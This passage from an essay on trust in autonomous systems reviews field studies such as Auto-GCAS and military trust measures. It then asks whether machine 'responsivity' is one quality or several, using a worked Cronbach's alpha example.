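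Lyons and colleagues also worried that pilots could use the arrowheads on the display to judge how close to the ground they dared to fly, and so take more risks than before. Ho and colleagues found that the arrowheads could change how pilots fly. This is a hard problem for designers of considerate machines, because a cue that helps people anticipate a takeover can also help them push the machine to its limit.

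Other field evidence is thinner. Wang et al. (2025) reviewed more than 200 hours of test flights between 2021 and 2023 with an aircraft that can fly with or without a pilot. They used three existing models of trust to interpret how people's trust changed during normal autonomous flight. Following the same programme for years improves on a one-hour experiment, but fitting models to past events can't show that the models are right, and normal flights provide little evidence about how trust survives a failure.

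In 2023 the US Defense Department set up a centre for measuring calibrated trust, and researchers working with it have collected measures of trust from 114 soldiers during exercises, simulations and training. But none of the field studies that measured trust varied responsivity. Chen and colleagues' data on chatbot users come from real use, are far larger than any of these studies, and could isolate the effect of waiting, but they don't include a measure of trust.

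### Is responsivity one quality or several?

The Arizona State criteria cover quite different abilities. A machine could have the right data, notice an overlooked message or put the commander's goals first without doing the other two. Some of the criteria can even conflict. A machine that always did what its user preferred would do well on preferences but badly on shared goals.

Razin and Feigh distinguish between reflective and formative qualities. A *reflective* quality shows up in people's answers to the items on a questionnaire. Anxiety is a plausible example, since it can cause both a racing heart and poor sleep, and people with more of one tend to have more of the other. A *formative* quality is defined by its items, as a university's position in a league table might be defined by its research, teaching and buildings. A university can have good buildings without good teaching, and its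 total depends on how much weight someone chose to give each item.

If responsivity is reflective, machines that do well on one criterion should usually do well on the others, and it would make sense to ask whether responsivity itself affects trust. If it is formative, the total score may be a convenient summary for a buyer, but it would be a poor guide to what causes trust, because two machines could get the same score for completely different reasons.

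A common statistic for internal consistency, Cronbach's alpha, won't settle this. It measures how far the answers to a set of items go together, and Razin and Feigh give 0.8 as the minimum for an established scale. But they also warn that it rises as researchers add items, and that it assumes the items measure a single thing. With *k* items and an average correlation *r* between them, the standardised version is

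alpha = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Suppose a questionnaire has 22 items, nearly as many as MATRIX, and measures two unrelated qualities. Half the items measure how well a machine anticipates needs, and half measure how well it serves shared goals. Items about the same quality correlate at 0.5, and items about different qualities at zero. The average correlation across all pairs is then about 0.24, and alpha is 0.87, so the questionnaire would pass the test comfortably despite measuring two separate things. Researchers would need to check which items correlate with each other, ideally across many machines, since ratings of a single machine may mostly show how much each person likes it.

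Auto-GCAS gives some reason to think that responsivity is several qualities rather than one. It seems excellent at timing its interventions, and it signals to the pilot what it is about to do. But it uses the same standard of timeliness for every aircraft, and its success doesn't seem to depend on learning individual pilots' habits. A tool that gave equal weight to learned preferences might give it a mediocre score, even though its pilots trust it with their lives. MATRIX could avoid this if raters marked the items on learned preferences as irrelevant, but then the scores for two machines would measure different things.

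For now it seems best to treat responsivity as a label for several qualities that designers have good reason to consider together. The Arizona State project could still be useful, because a profile of six scores could show designers that a machine understands its surroundings but interrupts at bad times, which a reliability figure would not. Researchers could extend the MASTOPIA experiment to vary the qualities one at a time, for example by giving some participants a model that points out overlooked documents and others a model that only learns how long they like their summaries to be. If both models raised trust by similar amounts at the same level of accuracy, the case for a single underlying quality would be stronger.
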